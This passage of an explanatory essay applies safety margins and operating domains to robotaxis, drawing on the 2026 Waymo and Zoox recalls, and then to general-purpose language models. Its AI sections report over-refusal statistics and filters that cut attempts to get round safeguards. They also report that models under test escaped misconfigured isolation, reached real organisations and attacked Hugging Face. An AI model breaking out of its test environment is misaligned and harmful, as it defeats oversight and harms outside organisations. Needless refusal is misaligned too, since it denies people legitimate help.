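Suppose the vehicle scores 1,000 stretches of street a day, two of which are really outside its domain. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ordinary stretches and on 3 for the other two. The threshold then has these effects:

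| Threshold | False alarms | Missed departures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 a day | One every 22 days |
| 2 | 23 a day | One every 3 days |
| 3 | 1 a day | One a day |

If tests show that the vehicle drives safely up to a score of 2.5, a threshold of 2 leaves a margin of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 1 triples the margin and prevents roughly one missed departure every four days, but adds about 136 false alarms a day. The change is worthwhile only if a missed departure is at least 500 times as bad as a false alarm. An over-specified threshold is as wasteful as an over-specified stopping distance. It is also harder to judge because a novelty score has no fixed relation to danger, so a harmless carnival float may score higher than a layer of wet leaves.

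Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the designers need a detector that better separates in-domain and out-of-domain scores. For example, if the out-of-domain scores were centred on 5, a threshold of 2.5 would give about 6 false alarms a day and one missed departure every 80 days.

### Why stopping is not always safe

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the vehicle does next. Usually it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which aims to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International's driving standard defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Brettin and colleagues stress that the remaining risk may be more than people accept, so they avoid calling the condition "safe". In their view, a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings is not performing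 a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated straight-line braking after a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road. They varied the braking and the reaction time of the driver behind, and concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback could be unsafe.

Whether it is safer to stop or keep moving can depend on traffic. Suppose the delivery vehicle can either stop in its lane for ten minutes or creep 200 metres to a lay-by, with a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting something on the way. If a car passes every six seconds and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the stopped vehicle, the total risk of stopping is about 1 in 1,000, so the lay-by is five times safer. If a car passes only once a minute, the risk of stopping falls to 1 in 10,000, and the vehicle should stay where it is. It should also avoid stopping on a railway crossing, in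 rising water or across a fire station's exit, so the designers need to map suitable stopping places before launch.

### The robotaxi recalls of 2026

After the fallback, somebody has to record the event and decide what to change. Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy that sets out how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and correct the problem. Some of this record is public for robotaxis in the United States, because companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Several filings from 2026 concern conditions that the cars did not handle as their makers intended. The failed assumptions below are inferences from the events in those filings.

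On 20 April, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car away, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports. The car had detected the hazard, so the faulty assumption seems to have been that slowing down was enough.

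Waymo narrowed the domain the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep 3,791 vehicles from driving where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

Both kinds of error may have followed. FOX 7 Austin reported that in early May a Waymo in Austin blocked traffic at water that drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble. This looks like a false alarm, although the witnesses' account does not establish how deep the water was in the Waymo's lane. That month the company also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

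In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars drove past freeway ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo attributed this to the software failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The designers had apparently assumed that the cars would recognise a closure from its signs and cones, and that a car avoiding one hazard would not steer into a worse one.

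Waymo restricted freeway driving again and changed the software on 3,871 vehicles. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and allowed more help from remote staff. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision or injury. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", citing the construction zones and the car that had tried to pass a police traffic break on 6 November. Waymo then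 suspended freeway service nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. Rivers describes the suspension as the interim remedy, and Waymo still had no final remedy at the end of November.

A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer and a collision followed. An instruction to stay stopped should still apply when a passing van hides the person who gave it. Waymo had completed a software update for this on 6 November.

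Zoox issued a recall after one of its empty robotaxis drove into a fire scene on 20 June. Heavy smoke had hidden the scene, and nobody had marked it with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Safe driving there seems to have depended on the scene being visible or marked. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires. On 15 July, it released software to all 105 affected vehicles that was better at detecting and responding to heavy smoke.

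Zoox found no other event of this kind. This is only partly reassuring, because one event is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number between about 0.03 and 5.6 over the same period. The filing also doesn't show how many smoky fires the cars had encountered.

### What a clean record proves

The designers need to know whether a change has worked, and the obvious evidence is a period without failures. Suppose the delivery vehicle fails at each crossing with probability p. If the crossings are independent, the chance of n crossings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

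p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

At 40 crossings a day, the vehicle completes about 1,500 in 38 days. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. At that rate, there would be about 29 failures in a year's 14,600 crossings. A single failure in the 1,500 would raise the bound to about 4.7/1,500. The designers would then need roughly 2,400 crossings in all, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.2%.

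The calculation applies only to the mix of conditions in the record. If 30 of the 1,500 crossings were on wet leaves, the upper bound on the failure rate for wet leaves alone is nearly 10%. In November, when half the crossings might be on wet leaves, the overall failure rate could be almost 5% and still be consistent with the log.

A new software version raises a similar doubt. If the developers update the vehicle every two weeks, each version completes only 560 crossings, which gives a bound of about 0.5%. They can carry some evidence over by replaying old recordings through the new version, but the recorded people can't react to it, which was also a limitation of Trautman and Krause's first tests. Releasing a fix also doesn't prove that it works. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymos that had continued to pass stopped school buses. The Straits Times reported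 that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed its fix.

Trials may not be independent either, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones. The 13 construction-zone events in Waymo's filing happened on only three dates. If the conditions that matter stay the same all day, 1,500 crossings in 38 days are closer to 38 trials, and the designers can claim only that fewer than about 8% of days would include a failure.

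The same reasoning applies to Waymo's return to freeways. Even if none of its cars had entered a closed lane between 25 June and the end of September, those 98 days would have been compatible with a car entering one on about one day a month.

### Enlarging the domain in stages

Designers can limit the harm from what they don't know by starting with a small domain and adding conditions in stages. For the delivery vehicle, the stages might be:

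| Stage | What is new | Evidence for a smaller margin |
|---|---|---|
| Main streets, dry daylight | Real traffic and pedestrians | Braking of at least 7 m/s² in 3,000 logged stops |
| Main streets in rain | Less grip, water on the lens | Braking of at least 5 m/s² in 3,000 wet stops, and people detected at 25 metres through a wet lens |
| Cobbled lanes in autumn | Leaves, slopes and short views | Brake tests on closed lanes through a whole leaf season, then a period at reduced speed |

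The figure of 3,000 comes from the same formula. After n independent stops, the designers can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/n of future stops under the same conditions will be worse than the worst one they saw. This is much more useful than counting collisions because every stop provides a measurement, even when nothing goes wrong.

Suppose the designers hold a 6-metre buffer for the lanes. In 300 brake tests, the worst surface would have added 3.5 metres to the stopping distance at the vehicle's intended speed. They can then be 95% confident that at most 1% of stops would need a buffer of more than 3.5 metres. If they accept that risk, they can reduce the buffer to 3.5 metres in those lanes. If they accept only one stop in 1,000 exceeding the buffer, they should keep it at 6 metres until they have about 3,000 tests.

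They should change one thing at a time. If they open the lanes and raise the speed limit in the same week, they may not be able to tell which change caused a failure. Each stage also needs a condition for returning to the previous stage, such as any stop that uses more than half the buffer.

A cautious margin on the domain can prevent the designers from learning whether they need it. If a vehicle parks whenever rain reaches 2 mm per hour, they get no evidence of how it performs at 4 mm per hour. They can collect that evidence with a safety driver on board, as Waymo planned to do on freeways after the California ban, according to CBS News.

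Waymo had expanded in stages. Baron reports, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, that it extended its service south from San Francisco from August 2024 and opened freeway rides in three metropolitan areas in November 2025. At the launch, one of its engineering directors said construction and police activity could be different on freeways. Both contributed to the ban a year later. Waymo had identified the right conditions, but ordinary freeway miles would have provided little evidence about them, because most miles contain neither a lane closure nor a traffic break. To judge how much evidence they have about such conditions, the designers should count closures instead of miles.

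Regulators can approve a much larger expansion than a company then makes. On 21 November 2025, California extended Waymo's permitted area to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, though the company had announced no timetable for using it, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). The permit limits where Waymo may operate, but Waymo still has to decide how much evidence it wants before entering each new area.

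### What the crash comparison leaves out

Despite the recalls, the best independent comparison suggests that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared federal reports of crashes involving highly automated vehicles with state records of police-reported crashes. From 2021 to 2024, driverless Waymos were in 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to Smart Cities Dive. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

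Waymo's crash rate in the study is based on about 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Given chance variation in a count of that size, the true reduction could be roughly 60% to 76%, which is still large. The results varied more between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. A company entering a new city therefore can't assume that the average reduction will apply there.

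The data also end before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, and before the software versions behind the 2026 recalls. IIHS describes the result as "on a limited scale" and notes that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. The comparison includes such drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

More importantly for margins, the study counts crashes. The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused none, so they would not have changed the crash rate, although construction workers may have been metres away. Crash rates are good evidence of how the cars did in the conditions they usually met, and the designers should use them for that. To check a particular domain assumption, the designers need records of how often the condition occurred and what the car did.

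Other companies do not have to publish their driverless mileage, according to ConsumerAffairs, so researchers can't readily calculate comparable rates for them. IIHS wants the federal monitoring system improved.

### The planned US standards and the UN rules

The UN rules of June 2026 bind manufacturers only in countries that apply them. In the US, NHTSA aims to finish its competency standards for automated vehicles before President Trump's current term ends in January 2029, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. Until then, federal regulators will continue to rely heavily on recalls, which come after a failure on the road.

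California's freeway ban shows how a regulator can make a company's return to a domain depend on evidence. The state will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its corrective action works, and will review evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News. The state's announcement did not say how much evidence would be enough. If the state wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 independent closures without entering any, using the software it intends to deploy. Cars with safety drivers could collect this evidence without passengers, but seven cars passing the same cones on the same night should count as one closure.

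## General-purpose AI systems without a fixed operating domain

Waymo's engineers could name the conditions that their cars handled badly, but the developer of a general-purpose language model often doesn't know what its customers will do with it. Such a model produces text or computer code in response to almost any written request. The company that runs the delivery vehicle might license one to answer messages about parcels, while a hospital uses the same model to summarise patients' notes, a school uses it to mark essays, and a security firm uses it to look for flaws in software.

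### Why a language model resists an ODD

The conditions that matter for a language model include the subject of a request, the person making it, their purpose and what they do with the answer. Subjects can't be measured on a scale and given a limit, as rainfall can, and the developer rarely sees the purpose or the consequences. A security engineer may ask for code that demonstrates a published flaw so that she can check a repair, and somebody planning an attack may type the same request word for word. An operational design domain (ODD) that describes only the text of requests can't distinguish the two cases.

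The limits of an ODD are also hard to enforce. The vehicle can stay out of a cobbled lane, but nobody can stop a customer from asking the parcel assistant about medicine. The assistant can decline to answer, but refusing can itself be dangerous. If a customer writes that her father has swallowed the tablets in the parcel and is struggling to breathe, the assistant shouldn't reply that it only deals with deliveries.

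### A separate domain for each use

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed defining an ODD anyway. In her view, nobody can assess the risk of a general model as a whole because it has too many applications, so developers and deployers should carry out a separate assessment for each intended use. Her basic scheme has five categories. For the parcel assistant, the company might fill them in like this:

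| Category | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Questions about parcels, and refunds of up to £20 |
| Users and other people | Customers, anyone who shares their address, and staff who take over difficult conversations |
| Vector, the route by which harm can arise | Typed messages, photographs of labels, the parcel database |
| Protected characteristics | Language, age, disability |
| Assets | Home addresses, delivery times, refund money |

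Combinations of rows matter more than single rows. An assessor who reads "other people" together with "home addresses" may notice that someone could use the assistant to find out when a former partner will be at home. The assistant would be doing its intended job of telling people when parcels will arrive. Khlaaf classes value alignment, the aim of making a system's goals match human values, as a kind of system requirement, and argues that safety must also cover harm from intended behaviour. The assessor rates each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity. The company could reduce the probability of this hazard by asking for an order number before giving a delivery time.

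Khlaaf argues that assessors can evaluate one use of a general model without first working out how to evaluate it for every conceivable task, even though its uses are open-ended. She lists 17 areas of application, but one of them, human health, includes both summarising a letter and calculating a dose. She compares the problem to aviation, where regulators certify a particular design and have no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle.

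This is a good answer for the parcel assistant, but a weaker one for a public chatbot that its developer markets as able to help with anything, because the intended use is then almost as broad as what the model can do. It also does not cover criminal use, because criminals will not submit a risk assessment.

Giving each deployer a narrower domain solves part of the problem. The delivery company knows its customers and can interview them, as the vehicle's designers interviewed people in the town. It can restrict the assistant to parcel records and pass other urgent messages to staff. But the company didn't train the model, and an update could change how the assistant behaves. The developer relies on the domain assumption that deployers will keep to their declared uses, which it can only partly enforce. Some dangers, such as an ability to help people break into computers, come with the model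 in any domain. Developers usually assess these by what the model can do, whatever its intended use.

### The safety margin in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* takes this approach. It is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which the Commission describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

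A company that signs must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, after adding a safety margin that accounts for three kinds of uncertainty. First, the source of the risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment. Second, the assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. Evaluators call this "under-elicitation", which is unrelated to eliciting requirements from stakeholders. Third, the safeguards may fail because someone gets round them or turns them off.

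The chapter gives no size, unit or formula for the margin. The developer chooses the tiers, decides how much risk is acceptable, and may express its estimate as a number or a word such as "moderate". It must justify these choices and give the EU's AI Office details of the margin. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which amounts to writing down its main assumptions about the domain.

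Suppose a model takes a test marked out of 100, and experts think that a dangerous ability begins at 80. New tools typically add 4 points after the test, with a 5% chance of adding more than 10. The testers typically miss 3 points, with a 5% chance of missing more than 11. A developer who adds the two cautious figures gets a margin of 21 points and restricts any model that scores 59 or more. If the uncertainties are independent and follow bell curves, however, the 95th percentile of their sum is

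4 + 3 + √(6² + 8²) = 17

and the restrictions could start at 63. A model that scores 61 would face them only because the margins had compounded, as they did for the vehicle's brakes.

Neither figure covers the safeguards. If the developer believes that its filter stops 99% of harmful requests but it stops only 95%, five times as many get through as expected, whatever the model scored. A margin on the test score can't protect against this, so the filter needs its own margin. For example, the developer could require the model to be acceptably safe even if the filter stops only 95%.

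### Thresholds below the feared capability

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests with an alert threshold set below the critical capability. Reaching the threshold should signal that a model may reach that capability before the next round of testing. The necessary gap depends partly on how often the developer tests. If scores can rise by 4 points a month and tests take place every three months, the threshold must be at least 12 points below the critical level. Monthly tests would reduce the gap to 4 points for the same model and accepted risk.

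In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer clearly rule this out. Placing the burden of proof this way provides a safety margin when the tests are uncertain, but poor tests can lead to unnecessary restrictions, and a developer whose tests could not rule out any risk would have to restrict every model.

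The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Reaching High gives some warning of Critical, but the distance between the two levels is not fixed.

Such distances are hardest to measure when a model does very well. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on the ExploitBench test and 42.4% on the ExploitGym test, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a test the model could have passed, so testers need harder tasks to measure any remaining margin.

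A model that reaches a threshold may still be released. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this means that, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI released it with stronger restrictions, including stricter isolation. Once a model has passed the threshold, safety depends on such measures, and the relevant margin is how far they can fall short before someone gets hurt.

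### A false assumption of isolation

An AI system's isolation during testing is an assumption about its operating domain, and that assumption can be false. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models reach real organisations. In the same month, models that OpenAI was testing carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reports.

If a test environment is connected to the outside world, the model is already in its operating domain during testing, although developers often treat testing as an earlier stage. The model is then operating without the safeguards that the developer planned for release. A capability threshold doesn't protect against this because it is based on what the model can do, regardless of what it is connected to.

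Even a small error rate can produce several faults when a developer sets up many test environments. If one environment in 1,000 has a faulty boundary, a developer that sets up 5,000 should expect about five faults. The developer could check each boundary before the model starts and stop the test if the check fails.

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

Broad restrictions are also a safety margin, but they lead models to refuse some people's harmless requests. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving a model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting the refusals. They usually include harmful requests as well, since a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

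Two earlier tests established this approach. XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues (2023), has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A typical safe prompt asks how to "kill" a computer process, which a crude filter may mistake for violence. OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues (2024), has 80,000 prompts generated by language models. On OR-Bench, models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

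Both tests deliberately use requests that look suspicious, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Developers need samples of real conversations to measure that. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic study of filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, reports such a figure. On a set of artificial attempts to get round the model's safeguards, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is within the range of chance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic for a newer version that uses much less computation. These are the developer's own measurements, but they show that a better filter can reduce refusals without accepting more harm, just as a better detector did for the vehicle's novelty alarm.

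Even a 0.05% refusal rate can be a burden if the refusals fall on a few people. If they all occur in the 1% of conversations that concern chemistry or biology, one in 20 of those conversations includes a refusal. A toxicologist might run into one every week, while most users never see any.

Harmful requests are also rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful and the filter catches 95 of them. If it also refuses 0.05% of the rest, it blocks about 500 harmless requests, or roughly five for each harmful one. Those refusals are well justified if the harmful requests could lead to mass poisoning, but not if they would only produce mildly offensive text, so a developer needs different margins for different harms. The preamble to the European Commission's chapter makes a similar point, encouraging methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities.

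### Verified access for known users

If much of the uncertainty is about who is asking, a developer can reduce it by verifying users' identities. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced OpenAI's pilot of this approach in February 2026. By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

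OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access, with example requests:

| Access | Demonstrate a published flaw | Try the demonstration on a live system |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Refuses, and offers a defensive alternative | No example given |
| Verified defenders | Helps | Refuses, and offers a defensive alternative |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, for specialised authorised work | No example given | Helps |

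OpenAI trained the most permissive version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary one. The ordinary model's extra caution thus compensates for not knowing who the user is, and some of it becomes unnecessary once OpenAI has verified them.

How much it can safely remove depends on the check. Suppose one in 200 people who ask for a demonstration intends harm, and the check turns away 90% of those people and 20% of the honest ones. About one in 1,600 of the people it accepts then intends harm, so the risk per accepted request is eight times lower. But one in five honest people is still refused, and these may include independent researchers and students who have no employer to vouch for them.

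A verified account can also be stolen. If 5,000 people have access and each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, the developer should expect about five thefts a year. OpenAI requires members who use its most permissive models to have stronger account security, and it still blocks requests such as those for credential theft. Verifying a defender's identity does not establish which systems they are targeting or whether they have permission, and OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about both.

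Astra has started with tighter limits. Android Central reports that at launch it was restricted to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, and blocked from creating exploits. Trusted users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme are to get more functions later, and Fortune reports that only a handful of partners would have the most advanced ones. This resembles the way the vehicle's domain was expanded in stages, except that the stages add groups of users rather than streets.

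The case for verified access is sound in principle, but little evidence supports it. OpenAI's account of the GPT‑5.5 levels includes sample answers and endorsements from partners, but not the share of legitimate requests that the model refused before and after verification, or the rate of misuse among verified users. Without both figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the narrower restrictions were safe or merely more convenient.

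### Public input to behaviour rules

Verification doesn't help with questions on which honest users disagree, such as how a model should discuss politics, but a developer can ask the public about them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and around a third of whom lived in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices.

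OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Because the participants had not read the document, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the document's rules. The participants' rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had previously trained the model on data related to human preferences, which might explain the match. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

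Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed rules. The researchers noticed some things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt.

The change whose wording is available was modest. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, the earlier rule allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording allows such content for a broad audience and makes clear that this applies to any topic, including a particular politician. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI declined to allow more political content tailored to individuals and postponed a change that would have allowed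 erotica for consenting adults, although participants supported both.

Unlike the hospital staff, whose requirements added to the boilers' margins, the people consulted here wanted narrower restrictions. They had less reason to be cautious because they judged each prompt in isolation. OpenAI points out that they considered erotica without weighing children's safety, and that the study did not ask them to consider large-scale political persuasion. Liking one tailored political message does not mean accepting the risk of a million of them. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* prohibits using the company's models for targeted or scaled manipulation.

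OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and its account reports no later measurement of harm or refusals. The rule on political content might have reduced needless refusals, but the change in wording is not evidence that it did, because models don't always follow their rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's rules 79% of the time on average and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. To find out what the new wording achieved, OpenAI would need to give the same harmless and harmful political requests to a model before and after the change.

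In the follow-up *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested whether the participants' reasons carried over to new answers. They turned the reasons into criteria for each prompt, such as presenting arguments for and against a basic income, then asked 982 people, 297 of them new, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement with the crowd's combined ranking was higher, at about 75%. This is useful evidence that the criteria capture something real about what people want, but the study did not test what happens when a model acts on those preferences.

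The criteria also conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted the relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues kept up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and they acknowledge that this shorter list often reflects the group's dominant views. With about 17 participants per prompt, even the dominant view can be uncertain. If 10 of 17 people prefer an answer, the true share in a larger population could be from about a third to four-fifths.

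More participants would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the models' responses did. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults for people with different values. That would suit matters such as tone or how much religious context to include, but not a rule that protects someone outside the conversation, like the former partner whose address is in the parcel database.
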